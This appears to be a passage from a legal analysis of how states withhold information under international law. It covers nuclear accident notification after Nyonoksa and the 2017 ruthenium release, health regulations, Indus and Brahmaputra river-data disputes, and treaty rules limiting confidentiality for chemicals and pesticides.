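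The argument about hazards was already weak, because American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times. The Indian expert answered that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report. He added that nobody was asking for military secrets, only for immediate notice of an accident.

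India had the stronger argument about the first notice, which reveals little about how a weapon works. It might reveal where a state keeps its weapons, but a crash or an explosion is often hard to hide anyway. The American concern was more reasonable about the later data, because the composition of a release can show what a device contained. The drafters could have made the first notice compulsory and given states some discretion over the later data.

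The nuclear powers offered promises instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *US will inform if radiation leaks* (1986) reports that the American energy secretary, John Herrington, pledged that the United States would voluntarily report any other nuclear accident with significant cross-border effects, and confirmed that this included military accidents. The Soviet Union and Britain had already made similar statements. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) repeated his country's pledge in writing that November.

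Other governments tried to make these promises firmer. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1993) collects their declarations. India said the Convention had "serious and inherent defects" but ratified it because of the five nuclear powers' "solemn assurances", which it treated as equal to other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka said they interpreted article 1 in light of the same promises.

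A public promise can bind a state in international law, as the International Court of Justice decided in 1974 about France's statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. But a promise binds only if the state intended it to, and a government that calls its notice voluntary can easily deny that intention. A ruling would also be hard to get, because the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France had all opted out of the Convention's compulsory dispute procedure by 1993.

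### Information given in confidence

A state that receives data under the Convention may use it "without restriction", unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. The Argentine expert complained that this clause had started as a promise to use the data only to protect health, not for political or commercial ends. He warned that the final version could hinder legitimate uses.

The clause does not specify what a government may do with confidential data. If a government learns in confidence that a cloud contains radioactive iodine, it can hand out iodine tablets, but people will want to know why. Since the Convention is meant to reduce harm to health, a sensible reading would let the government tell people whatever they need to know to protect themselves.

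The clause may also protect the notifying state less than it appears to. Under article 4, the IAEA must give the data it receives to any party or IAEA member that asks, with no exception for confidential data. A government might therefore hesitate to send the IAEA anything it would not show to an adversary.

France's expert went further, saying that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information if disclosing it might endanger their national security. One delegation's statement cannot add an exception to a treaty. The confidentiality clause is also evidence against such an exception, because it is written for states that share sensitive data and ask for it to be kept confidential.

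### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. According to The Moscow Times (2019), Russia acknowledged that five nuclear workers had died during a rocket engine test at sea. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said its staff had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) described the device as a suspected nuclear-powered cruise missile. The US government said in October 2019 that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering such a missile from the sea.

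Russia's weather service measured a brief rise in radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, to between four and sixteen times the normal level. It later reported short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum, which form when atoms split. One loses half its radioactivity in less than an hour and a half, so it cannot have come from a power source filled weeks earlier. The measurements therefore support the American account.

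Under article 1 of the Convention, the duty to notify covers a reactor "wherever located", presumably even inside a missile, but the article's list does not seem to include an isotope power source for a missile. Other states could not tell whether Russia had to notify them without knowing the design that Russia wanted to hide.

Even if a reactor was involved, Russia could have argued that the release was too small to matter abroad. Norway measured traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border in the following days, but its stations detect such traces every year, and it could not link these to the explosion. The Soviet promise of 1986 also covered only accidents with significant effects across borders. Russia probably broke no binding duty to notify, although only Russia had the measurements needed to confirm this.

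Some of the missing measurements should have come from Russian stations that normally send data automatically to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for secret nuclear tests. Gordon reports that the two stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. The Moscow Times adds that Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, count five stations in all.

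Russian officials first blamed communication and network problems. Then, on 20 August, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Russia would not have needed this defence if a network fault had stopped the data. A single fault would probably also have cut off the stations together, rather than three days apart.

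The cloud's calculated path is another reason for suspicion. The University of Vienna (2019) calculated that the cloud would reach Zalesovo on 13 August, the day that station stopped sending data. But Bilibino stopped on the same day, and it lay outside the map of the simulated cloud. Two stations were back by 19 August and sending the missing data, so their detectors had apparently kept working, which is consistent with either a broken connection or a deliberate pause.

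Ryabkov had a reasonable legal point, because the test-ban treaty had not entered into force. However, Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) notes that Russia had opted into the data-sharing system as a whole. Ryabkov's argument also concerned only the CTBTO, so it could not excuse Russia from any duty to its neighbours under other rules.

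All 184 signatories of the test-ban treaty, including the United States, can see the CTBTO's data. Daryl Kimball, an American arms control advocate, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion. Those details are a real military secret, but they cover only some of what the Convention would have required Russia to share.

| Data required by article 5 | Use to a neighbour | What it could reveal about a secret missile |
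|---|---|---|
| Time and location | To forecast where the cloud will go | Little, once the explosion is public |
| Cause and likely development | To know whether the release will continue | Why the design failed |
| Composition and quantity of the release | To choose medicines and restrict food | The type of fuel and reactor |
| Weather and monitoring results | To decide who should stay indoors | Little from total radiation levels, more from a list of isotopes |
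| Protective measures outside the site | To take similar precautions | Hardly anything |

Russia could have published total radiation levels from every station and said whether the cloud contained radioactive iodine, while still withholding the cause and the full list of isotopes. This would have given neighbouring states most of the information they needed for the first few days and told a weapons designer fairly little.

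### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 that no state had reported. The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region, and none knew of an event that could explain it. Rosatom said there had been no incidents at any of its sites.

*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson et al., 2019) combined about 1,100 air measurements with 200 fallout measurements. The pattern pointed to a spent nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Rosatom's Mayak plant, and ruled out a crashed satellite and a release in Romania. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that the data came from 176 stations in 29 countries.

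Mayak also has a military history, so the 2017 ruthenium release could have come from a weapons programme. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*. They compared the stable ruthenium isotopes in dust collected by a Vienna air filter during the release with those in four filters from before and after. Fuel for weapons plutonium leaves the reactor early, when nearly all the splitting atoms are still uranium. Civilian fuel stays in much longer, and by the end more than half of the splitting atoms are plutonium, which produces a different mix of ruthenium isotopes. The ruthenium in the Vienna filter matched that of civilian fuel from a Russian type of reactor, diluted with natural ruthenium.

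Russian institutions disputed that Mayak was the source. One scientist argued that if it were, the soil around it would have contained hundreds of thousands of times the normal concentration. An inspector who visited in November 2017 reported no sign that anything unusual had happened the month before. These objections do not outweigh the measurements, because the evidence from the site came from the state under suspicion and independent investigators could not easily check it.

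A fuel reprocessing plant clearly falls under article 1, but the threshold gives Russia a possible defence here too. Masson and colleagues called the levels measured abroad "innocuous". On the Dutch expert's reading of article 1, this would not be enough to establish that defence. France's radiation protection institute estimated in November 2017 that an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the site. If that was also true in the Urals, the accident was serious enough to report.

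Russia did not claim that the information was secret. A secrecy exception was unnecessary, as it was with the unanswered questions about the Astravets nuclear plant. Claiming one would have harmed Russia's position, because claiming secrecy for the details of an accident means admitting that it happened.

### The American position on the Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations (2005) impose a similar duty for disease outbreaks. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event on its territory that may constitute "a public health emergency of international concern", whatever its origin. Under article 9, it must also report risks it learns of outside its territory, "as far as is practicable". The previous regulations covered only three diseases. The 2005 regulations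 contain no general exception for national security.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. Today a government would probably have to report such an outbreak if it could affect other countries, even if reporting it might expose a weapons programme.

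The United States accepted the Regulations in 2007 with one reservation and three understandings, or statements of how it interprets the text. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Health Regulations (2005)* gives them in full. The reservation concerns the division of powers between the federal government and the American states. In one of the understandings, the United States says it would not consider it practicable under article 9 to report anything that would "undermine the ability of the U.S. Armed Forces to operate effectively".

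This understanding applies only to risks outside the United States. It could cover an unknown illness among American troops at a base abroad, but not a leak from an army laboratory in Maryland. For the risks it covers, it is broader than article 14 of the prevention articles because the information withheld need not be vital to national security, and the United States does not promise to share as much of the rest as possible.

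Iran objected in June 2007, saying that most states in the negotiations had strongly rejected an American proposal to exclude the armed forces and that the United States was now putting its own interests above its obligations. If Iran's account of the negotiations is accurate, the objection is strong, because a state should not use a declaration to obtain what it failed to get into the text. The United States would reply that "practicable" leaves room for military needs. That argument is plausible for a short delay during an operation, but much less so for permanent silence about a spreading disease.

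However, Iran also rejected another American understanding, under which states must report deliberate as well as accidental releases of biological, chemical or radioactive material. On that point, the United States wanted a wider duty to disclose than Iran did.

The military understanding may matter less in future, since the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. But other countries could copy the understanding, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *USA military exemptions international treaty law* discusses whether Australia should.

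### Whether outside detection can replace disclosure

Sweden's measurements ended the Soviet silence about Chernobyl, and the drafters of the Convention evidently saw monitoring as a safeguard. Article 8 requires the IAEA, on request, to study a monitoring system for a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the Convention. The drafters left out a proposed article requiring affected states to send their measurements to the IAEA. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* records that in 2017 the IAEA had to ask European networks for their measurements.

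Monitoring stations can easily identify radioactive isotopes in tiny amounts, so they can detect a cloud long before it becomes dangerous. A government that expects its neighbours to find out has less reason to stay silent, although it may still deny everything, as in the ruthenium case.

A bigger weakness of measurements abroad is delay. Fallout had reached Sweden before anyone there knew about Chernobyl, and iodine tablets work best if people take them before or shortly after exposure. Researchers took almost three years to establish what kind of fuel the ruthenium had come from. Measurements abroad also cannot show how much radioactive material is still in a damaged plant, or whether another explosion is likely. Only the state of origin can provide that information in time for other states to act on it.

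Detection also depends on where the stations are and who controls them. The University of Vienna calculated that the Nyonoksa cloud would not have reached a CTBTO station outside Russia until about 18 August, ten days after the explosion. Until then, Russia could keep most of the evidence from the network by switching off its own stations.

The method works only for dangers that leave traces outside the country. Anthrax spores in one Soviet city left none, and a fault inside an AI model would leave none either. The Health Regulations partly address this problem for disease. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* explains that the WHO may gather information from sources other than governments. A doctor's report or a sick traveller can prompt questions that the government would rather avoid.

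Outside detection is therefore most useful for making a state of origin answer questions. Air samples would easily give a neighbour the documented grounds it needs to request notification under article 11 of the prevention articles. Rosatom's statement that there had been no incidents would hardly count as the documented explanation that the state of origin must give in reply.

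## River-flow data treated as a security matter in South Asia

A downstream country cannot easily measure river water that has not yet reached it, whereas European monitoring stations could detect a radioactive cloud without Russia's help. The downstream country needs daily readings from upstream, including many that look unimportant at the time. Governments in South Asia and China have stopped supplying such data during political disputes, and have rarely relied on a secrecy exception to do so.

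### Why downstream countries need the data

On 9 April 2000 a landslide in Tibet dammed the Yigong, a tributary of the river that becomes the Brahmaputra in India. A lake rose behind the debris until it burst through on 10 June. The flood killed about 30 people in India and left more than 50,000 homeless. China and India had no agreement on sharing data about the river. Anyone monitoring the lake's level could have expected a flood weeks ahead, but a gauge at the Indian border would have shown it only as it arrived.

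Dams make a river harder to predict because their operators can release or hold back water at any time. Baglihar, an Indian hydroelectric plant on the Chenab upstream of Pakistan, is allowed 37.5 million cubic metres of "pondage", water stored briefly to generate electricity when demand is high, according to Pakistani submissions summarised in the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025). Emptying that store in twelve hours would add nearly 870 cubic metres a second to the river. If the river were carrying 150 cubic metres a second, refilling the store would take its entire flow for almost three days.

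The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 limits such swings. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan the use of three western ones, including the Chenab. India may still build certain hydroelectric plants on the western rivers. Over a week, a plant must release as much water as it receives. Its daily release must generally be between 30 and 130 per cent of that day's inflow. Pakistan can measure what crosses the border, but it cannot work out the percentage without knowing how much water entered the reservoir.

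### India's classification rules

India's water ministry classifies flow data from the Indus basin and the joint basin of the Ganges, Brahmaputra and Meghna under its Hydro-Meteorological Data Dissemination Policy, issued in 2013 and revised in 2018. Indian researchers may apply for the data but must promise to keep them secret. Because the data are classified by basin, the policy can cover a figure that reveals nothing about a dam or a military site, much like the blanket categories of Slovakia's nuclear regulator.

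India has some reason for caution, since a saboteur could use a dam's operating records. Long records of a river's flow are also useful to a neighbour that wants a larger share of the water. But protecting a bargaining position is hardly "vital" to national security in the sense of article 14 of the prevention articles. India publishes flood forecasts and current water levels for stations on the Ganges and the Brahmaputra, so it evidently doesn't regard every reading from these rivers as dangerous.

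Foreign governments receive data from the classified basins through separate agreements.

| Recipient | Agreement | What India agreed to send |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Ganges Water Treaty, 1996 | Daily dry-season flows at the Farakka barrage, which joint teams measure |
| Bangladesh | Flood-warning arrangements | Monsoon readings from stations on the Ganges, Brahmaputra, Teesta and other rivers |
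| Pakistan | Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | Daily flows, reservoir releases and canal withdrawals, normally in monthly batches; warnings of floods and unusual releases; design data for new plants |
| Pakistan | Yearly arrangement dating from 1989 | Additional readings in the flood season |

Under the Ganges treaty, India gives Bangladesh flow figures that it keeps from its own public. Bangladesh needs them to check its share of the water, which is half the total flow at Farakka when that flow is 70,000 cubic feet a second or less. The treaty's original thirty-year term ends on 12 December 2026. The two countries have no such treaty for the Teesta, and Bangladesh has no comparable right to dry-season data on that river.

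Gaps in the data can have innocent causes. During the floods of August 2024, Bangladeshi officials accused India of opening the Dumbur dam in Tripura without warning. India denied this and said it had sent data showing rising water levels until 3 p.m. on 21 August, before a power failure at 6 p.m. disrupted communications. Such a disruption is plausible because floods often destroy the equipment needed to report them.

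India's classification rules are domestic law, so they cannot excuse India from sending information that a treaty requires. They matter most where no agreement exists or where one has lapsed. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian police officers in Kashmir, India did not renew its yearly flood-season arrangement with Pakistan. It said it would still send the flood warnings that the Indus treaty required. Because the arrangement had expired, India could stop sending the additional readings without invoking a secrecy exception or suspending any agreement.

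### The missing Brahmaputra data of 2017

China agreed in 2002 to send India flood-season readings from three stations in Tibet. By 2017 the agreed season ran from 15 May to 15 October. That August, India's foreign ministry said it had received no readings since the season began. At the time, Chinese and Indian troops were facing each other at Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim.

The standoff ended on 28 August. Two weeks later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was upgrading and renovating the relevant station and could not collect the data. But that month a Bangladeshi official told the BBC that China was still sending Bangladesh readings from its three stations in Tibet.

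If the Bangladeshi official was right, the Chinese explanation is hard to believe. But the Doklam standoff cannot explain why China sent nothing at first, because the data should have started arriving about a month before the standoff began. The standoff may explain why the gap lasted. China resumed sending data in 2018.

China stopped sending data and later gave a technical reason, as Russia did when its radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting in 2019. China did not claim that the readings were secret or suspend the agreement. A secrecy claim would have been awkward while Bangladesh was receiving the same readings, and a technical reason is difficult for a neighbour to disprove without visiting the station.

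The agreement expired in 2023. In August 2025 China promised to share information with India in emergencies, on humanitarian grounds. The month before, it had begun building a very large hydroelectric project on the same river, so India will increasingly need to know how China operates its dams as well as how much rain has fallen.

### India's decision to hold the Indus treaty in abeyance

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 23 April India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism".

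The Court of Arbitration reproduces the letter that India sent on 24 April. India wrote that population growth and the need for clean energy had changed the circumstances of the treaty, and that Pakistan had refused to renegotiate it. India also complained that "security uncertainties" caused by terrorism had kept it from fully using its rights under the treaty. It did not claim there that flow data could help an attacker, nor did it ask to keep any particular figure secret. Pakistan replied that "abeyance" was not a term of international law and that the treaty remained in force.

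India stopped sending Pakistan routine river-flow data. In May and early June, Pakistan recorded two sharp swings in the flow of the Chenab. It said the emptying and refilling of the Baglihar reservoir had almost certainly caused them, and pointed to spikes in the river's sediment. Pakistan's Indus commissioner asked his Indian counterpart for an explanation on 27 May, but Pakistan had received no reply by 11 June. The sediment makes Pakistan's account plausible, but India's records of inflows and releases would be much better evidence.

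India still warned Pakistan of a flood risk on the river Tawi in August 2025, but it sent the warning through its high commission in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commissioners and described it as humanitarian.

### The dispute over the dam logbooks

Pakistan started an arbitration over Indian dams in 2016. India asked instead for a neutral expert, an engineer who decides technical questions under the treaty, and the World Bank set both procedures in motion in 2022. India recognises only the expert and regards the five-member Court of Arbitration as illegal. The treaty lets a court of arbitration decide whether it has jurisdiction, and this one decided in 2023 that it did, though India's objection to parallel proceedings has some force because the two bodies could disagree about the same dams.

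Pakistan suspected India of exaggerating how much electricity its plants would generate at peak hours to justify larger reservoirs. It wanted the arbitrators to see the logbooks of the Baglihar and Kishenganga plants because they would help show how much of the storage India really used. The Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 19* (29 January 2026) required India to produce the logbooks by 9 February or dispute which documents the order covered.

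The arbitrators held that India could not refuse to produce the documents merely because it thought the court lacked jurisdiction. They accepted that the documents might need to stay confidential, but saw no reason to withhold them from another body deciding disputes under the same treaty. If India refused, they could draw an adverse inference or order Pakistan to supply its own copies. NDTV's *India Holds Firm Against International Court Order On Indus Waters Treaty* cites Indian government sources as saying that India did not respond to the court's communications and that, with the treaty in abeyance, it was "not bound to respond". Aaj News' *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that India missed the deadline.

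India gave the neutral expert the Kishenganga logbook in July 2024 and the Baglihar logbook in January 2025, and Pakistan received both in confidence. India could therefore hardly have argued that they were too secret for Pakistan to see. The expert allowed Pakistan to pass them to the arbitrators, who admitted them in March 2026 on condition that they stay confidential.

The logbooks proved less useful than Pakistan had hoped. The Court of Arbitration noted in its *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) that it had no figures for the water entering the two reservoirs and only coarse data on the shape of their beds. Pakistan had also measured India's use of the storage inconsistently, and other methods gave higher results. The Court said the material raised "considerable questions and concerns" about the size of the reservoirs, but made no finding on how much storage India had used.

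The ruling on future plants may matter more. India must send Pakistan design and flow data at least six months before construction begins, and must explain why the planned storage complies with the treaty. If India does not supply this information, even during a dispute, it has failed to prove that the plant complies. This is close to the presumption against India that Pakistan had requested.

The approach avoids some of the difficulty with adverse inferences, because the arbitrators need not guess what a missing document contains. It works because the treaty requires India, as the builder, to justify its design. Under the prevention articles, by contrast, a state that has received no notification must first document its own grounds for concern. Pakistan had not claimed that India broke its duty to share data, so the arbitrators did not decide that question.

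India's foreign ministry called the Court of Arbitration's award on maximum pondage "null and void" (The Wire, 2026). *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026) describes the award as binding and without appeal. The Permanent Court of Arbitration acts only as the secretariat in this case.

### Suspending a treaty instead of claiming a secret

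On 31 August 2026 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that the abeyance had no legal effect and that the treaty remained fully in force. India had not attended the April hearing. The arbitrators therefore took its arguments from official letters and public statements, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026).

They held that even if Pakistan had supported terrorism, this would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of rivers. They also held that the changes India cited, such as population growth, did not meet the strict conditions for suspending a treaty, and that the abeyance was not a lawful countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Among other faults, India's would have disabled the treaty's procedures for settling disputes.

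The arbitrators also restricted concreting at Ratle, another Indian plant on the Chenab, until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which ThePrint expects in July 2027. They ordered India to report any change to the construction schedule because it had stopped sharing updates voluntarily. India rejected the ruling and said it would not affect Indian projects, according to The New Indian Express' *India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters ruling, says it has ‘no jurisdiction’* (2026). In October, Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described India's terms as unchanged.

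By declaring the whole treaty in abeyance, India stopped sending routine data altogether without having to show that any of it was sensitive. A secrecy exception would have given it much less freedom. Under a clause like article 14, India would have had to justify each refusal by the content of the data and share as much of the rest as possible. It could perhaps have withheld details of how Baglihar's gates are controlled, but hardly last month's flow in the Chenab.

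The legal test for suspending a treaty is stricter than the test for a security exception. Suspension normally requires a serious breach, a fundamental change of circumstances or the other state's consent, while a state with a real military secret can meet a security exception even if its neighbour has done nothing wrong. But the stricter test gives the downstream country little protection if the upstream state ignores an adverse ruling. Narrower wording on secrecy would not have helped Pakistan either, because the Indus treaty contains no secrecy exception.

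Article 31 of the Watercourses Convention lets states withhold only information vital to their defence or security, but the convention did not apply to any of these disputes. China voted against it in 1997, India and Pakistan abstained, and none of the three has joined it. Bangladesh voted for it but was not a party in June 2025, when it became the first South Asian country to join the separate UNECE Water Convention.

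Customary law still binds all four countries, but it probably requires them only to warn of a known flood, not to share daily river-flow readings. India and China have both described their emergency warnings as humanitarian, which makes it easier for them to deny a legal duty to give future warnings.

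## Treaties that list what may not be kept secret

A treaty can limit what information a state may keep secret, provided the state keeps applying the treaty, unlike India with the Indus treaty. Four treaties on chemicals and biotechnology have a non-confidential list, which names information that nobody may treat as confidential, or a one-sentence rule with the same effect. The Aarhus Convention has a rule on emissions that overrides commercial secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states hide unrelated secrets from inspectors if the inspectors can still check compliance.

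### What the lists cover

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Before a new organism enters a country's environment, the exporter normally has to send that country's government information about it and wait for consent. Article 21 lets the exporter mark parts of this information as confidential, but the exporter must justify the claim if asked. A government that rejects the claim must consult the exporter and offer an internal review before disclosing the information.

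Article 21(6) exempts four items from confidentiality: the exporter's name and address, "a general description" of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and "any methods and plans for emergency response". The emergency plans are probably the most useful to people living near a hazard, but article 14 of the prevention articles does not guarantee access to them. The summary is less useful than the full risk assessment because readers cannot use it to check the conclusion.

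The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in dangerous chemicals and pesticides. Its list of information that may not be kept confidential, in the text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (2004), includes safety data sheets, expiry dates, precautionary measures and the summary results of toxicity tests. It also includes what a government must submit when it bans or severely restricts a chemical, such as the chemical's name and uses. The production date is "generally" not confidential under the convention, and EU law goes further by including it in its own list. The FAO, the UN agency that helps run the convention, explains that governments should be able to send listed information to other states or publish it.

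The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts pollutants that stay in the environment for a long time. Article 9(5) provides that "information on health and safety of humans and the environment" is not confidential, but does not list specific documents (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001). Article 17(5) of the Minamata Convention of 2013, on mercury, uses almost the same words (United Nations edition).

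A drafter could borrow wording from these treaties to cover a pesticide plant near a border, although none of them was written for that case. The table shows how well each treaty's wording would serve the neighbouring state.

| Provision | What nobody may treat as confidential | What the plant's neighbour might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena, article 21(6) | Exporter's name and address, general description, summary of the risk assessment, emergency plans | The data behind the assessment, and perhaps the exact chemicals |
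| Rotterdam, article 14(3) | Details of banned or severely restricted chemicals, safety data sheets, expiry dates, precautions, summaries of toxicity tests | The quantities in the tanks, and the identity of intermediates that never leave the plant |
| Stockholm, article 9(5), and Minamata, article 17(5) | Information on the health and safety of humans and the environment | Anything a tribunal regards as business information |

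A specific list is easier to enforce than the general rule, but it leaves out facts the drafters did not foresee. The general rule covers those facts, but a state can argue, as in the Sellafield case, that business figures fall outside it. A treaty could reduce both problems by stating the general rule and then naming the facts most likely to cause disputes.

These provisions also depend on a separate duty to supply the information. The Stockholm Convention requires states only to "facilitate or undertake" exchanges on certain subjects, so a reluctant government could admit that a fact is not confidential and still be slow to send it. The convention's rule on what may not be kept confidential would be more useful alongside article 8 of the prevention articles, which requires a state to hand over its assessment and the data behind it.

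The provisions do not distinguish between commercial and military secrets. Read literally, they would prevent a government from withholding a listed fact from another member by classifying it as a defence secret. That is much stronger protection than under article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention, which lets states apply their national secrecy laws. But a government with a real military reason for secrecy would probably dispute that reading.

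### The emissions rule and the pesticide cases

Under article 4(4)(d) of the Aarhus Convention, an authority cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. The EU put this rule into a 2003 directive for national authorities and a 2006 regulation for its own institutions. Neither the convention nor the regulation defines "information on emissions", but the EU's Court of Justice defined it on 23 November 2016, in two cases about pesticides.

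The first case, C-673/13 P, concerned glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Two environmental groups had asked the European Commission for documents on glyphosate's first approval, and the Commission released everything except part of a German draft assessment. The withheld part covered glyphosate's detailed composition, its manufacturing process, its impurities and the composition of finished products, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016). In 2013 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that the groups should receive the information on impurities and finished products.

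In the second case, C-442/14, a Dutch bee protection group asked a regulator for 84 documents on pesticides and similar products. The regulator agreed to release 35, including laboratory studies of how the insecticide imidacloprid affects bees and measurements of residues in pollen, nectar and honey. Bayer, which held many of the product authorisations, objected that the release would infringe copyright and expose commercial secrets.

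The Court held that emissions include pesticides sprayed on a field, not only releases from installations such as factories and power stations.

| Authorities must release | Commercial secrecy may still protect |
|---|---|
| The nature, composition, quantity, date and place of actual releases, and of those foreseeable in normal or realistic use | Data on purely hypothetical releases, such as tests far above the authorised dose |
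| Information that lets the public check whether the official assessment of those releases is correct | Information that merely has some link to emissions, even a direct one |
| Data on medium and long-term effects, including residues and the drift of spray | Other contents of the same document, if the authority can separate them |

The right to check the official assessment is the most valuable part of this for a neighbouring state. A state of origin would not satisfy that right by disclosing only its conclusion, such as the highest concentration of a chemical at the border. But the Court also held that the General Court had gone too far in the glyphosate case by accepting any "sufficiently direct" link to emissions, and it sent the case back. This limit is hard to apply because almost any technical fact about a pesticide could help somebody check an assessment.

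Bayer and the German government had argued that a broad reading would violate property rights and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. According to FRA's *CJEU C‑442/14 / Judgment* (2016), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the Court answered that the trade agreement allows disclosure where it is necessary to protect the public, and that EU lawmakers were entitled to put environmental protection ahead of business secrecy. The Court added that its reading did not make whole authorisation files public.

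The emissions rule has two gaps that matter for dangerous installations, and the first concerns accidents. A tank fire is not part of a pesticide plant's normal operation, so the owner could argue that the resulting cloud is a hypothetical emission. The Court's wording favours the owner, although the Court was thinking of products that farmers deliberately spray and might treat a serious accident risk differently.

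The second gap is national security. The directive stops authorities from citing commercial secrecy to refuse a request for emissions data, but they can still cite public security or national defence. The regulation also keeps the security grounds for EU institutions, requiring them only to interpret those grounds narrowly and consider whether the information relates to emissions. Under the directive, Slovakia's nuclear regulator could therefore still have cited the risk of an attack to withhold the Mochovce fission product data, even if those data counted as information on emissions.

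### Disputes since 2016

The environmental groups lost the glyphosate case when it returned to the General Court. Campbell and Burchi (2018), in *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization*, report that the judges refused access to information on the impurities and composition. The file dated from the EU's first approval of glyphosate as an active substance. Member states authorise the finished products later, and these may differ greatly from those described in the file. The judges concluded that the file had at most a link to emissions.

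The Commission had argued that the public could already see glyphosate's possible effects in the released parts of the report. According to von Holleben's *Judgment of the General Court of the EU on access to information*, those parts covered the impurities that officials considered relevant. Releasing only those parts is a reasonable compromise if the officials chose correctly, but an outside chemist who suspects that they overlooked an impurity cannot check without the full list.

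A court ruling in March 2019 was more favorable to public access. Four members of the European Parliament had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for unpublished studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while EFSA found a cancer risk unlikely. According to the General Court (2019), both sides in the case agreed that the two agencies differed because of studies that the cancer agency had not been able to examine. EFSA had released the raw data and findings from the requested studies but withheld the methods and the discussion of results.

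The General Court annulled the refusal for the twelve most important studies. Farmers had used glyphosate for years, so its emissions were "a reality", and the rule also covered information on their effects on people. The result was sensible, since scientists need to know a study's method to judge its findings. But the politicians had requested the studies in March 2016, and the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017, more than a year before the judgment.

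A Court of Justice ruling in March 2025 had mixed results for companies. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises it in *EU Judgement on Public Access to Information Regarding Biocides* (2025). The case concerned a French report comparing two active substances, and the Court decided that such a report is not, in principle, information on emissions. It also held that, once a biocide is on the market, an authority cannot refuse access to the analytical methods behind the comparison, though it need not disclose the results.

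Three months later the agrochemical company Arysta failed in court to keep secret the co-formulants (ingredients other than the active substance) of a fungicide, Captan 80 WG. Arysta argued that it had submitted the list only for a "representative" product, to show that the active substance could qualify for renewal. The General Court (2025) noted that the same product was already on sale. The lists for the representative product and the product on sale differed only in the code number of one ingredient, because one list used an obsolete number. Since the emissions rule applied, the judges did not have to consider how much harm disclosure would do to Arysta.

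Farmers spray active substances and co-formulants onto the same fields, but *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a case note on the judgment, finds that the EU's rules on assessing active substances provide less transparency for co-formulants than for active substances.

The judges distinguished Arysta's case from the 2018 glyphosate case mainly because captan was already in use. That distinction makes sense for a rule about emissions, but it means the rule helps the public least before the first approval, when objections could do the most good. Under the prevention articles, the state of origin must inform its neighbour before it licenses the activity. A treaty that adopted the emissions rule would therefore have to cover planned activities expressly.

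### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects military sites and civilian factories to inspection. It covers civilian factories because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Manufacturers use phosphorus trichloride to make glyphosate, for example, but it can also be used to make nerve agents. A member state cannot use industrial secrets as a reason not to declare a plant. It must supply the required facts, and the convention restricts who may see them.

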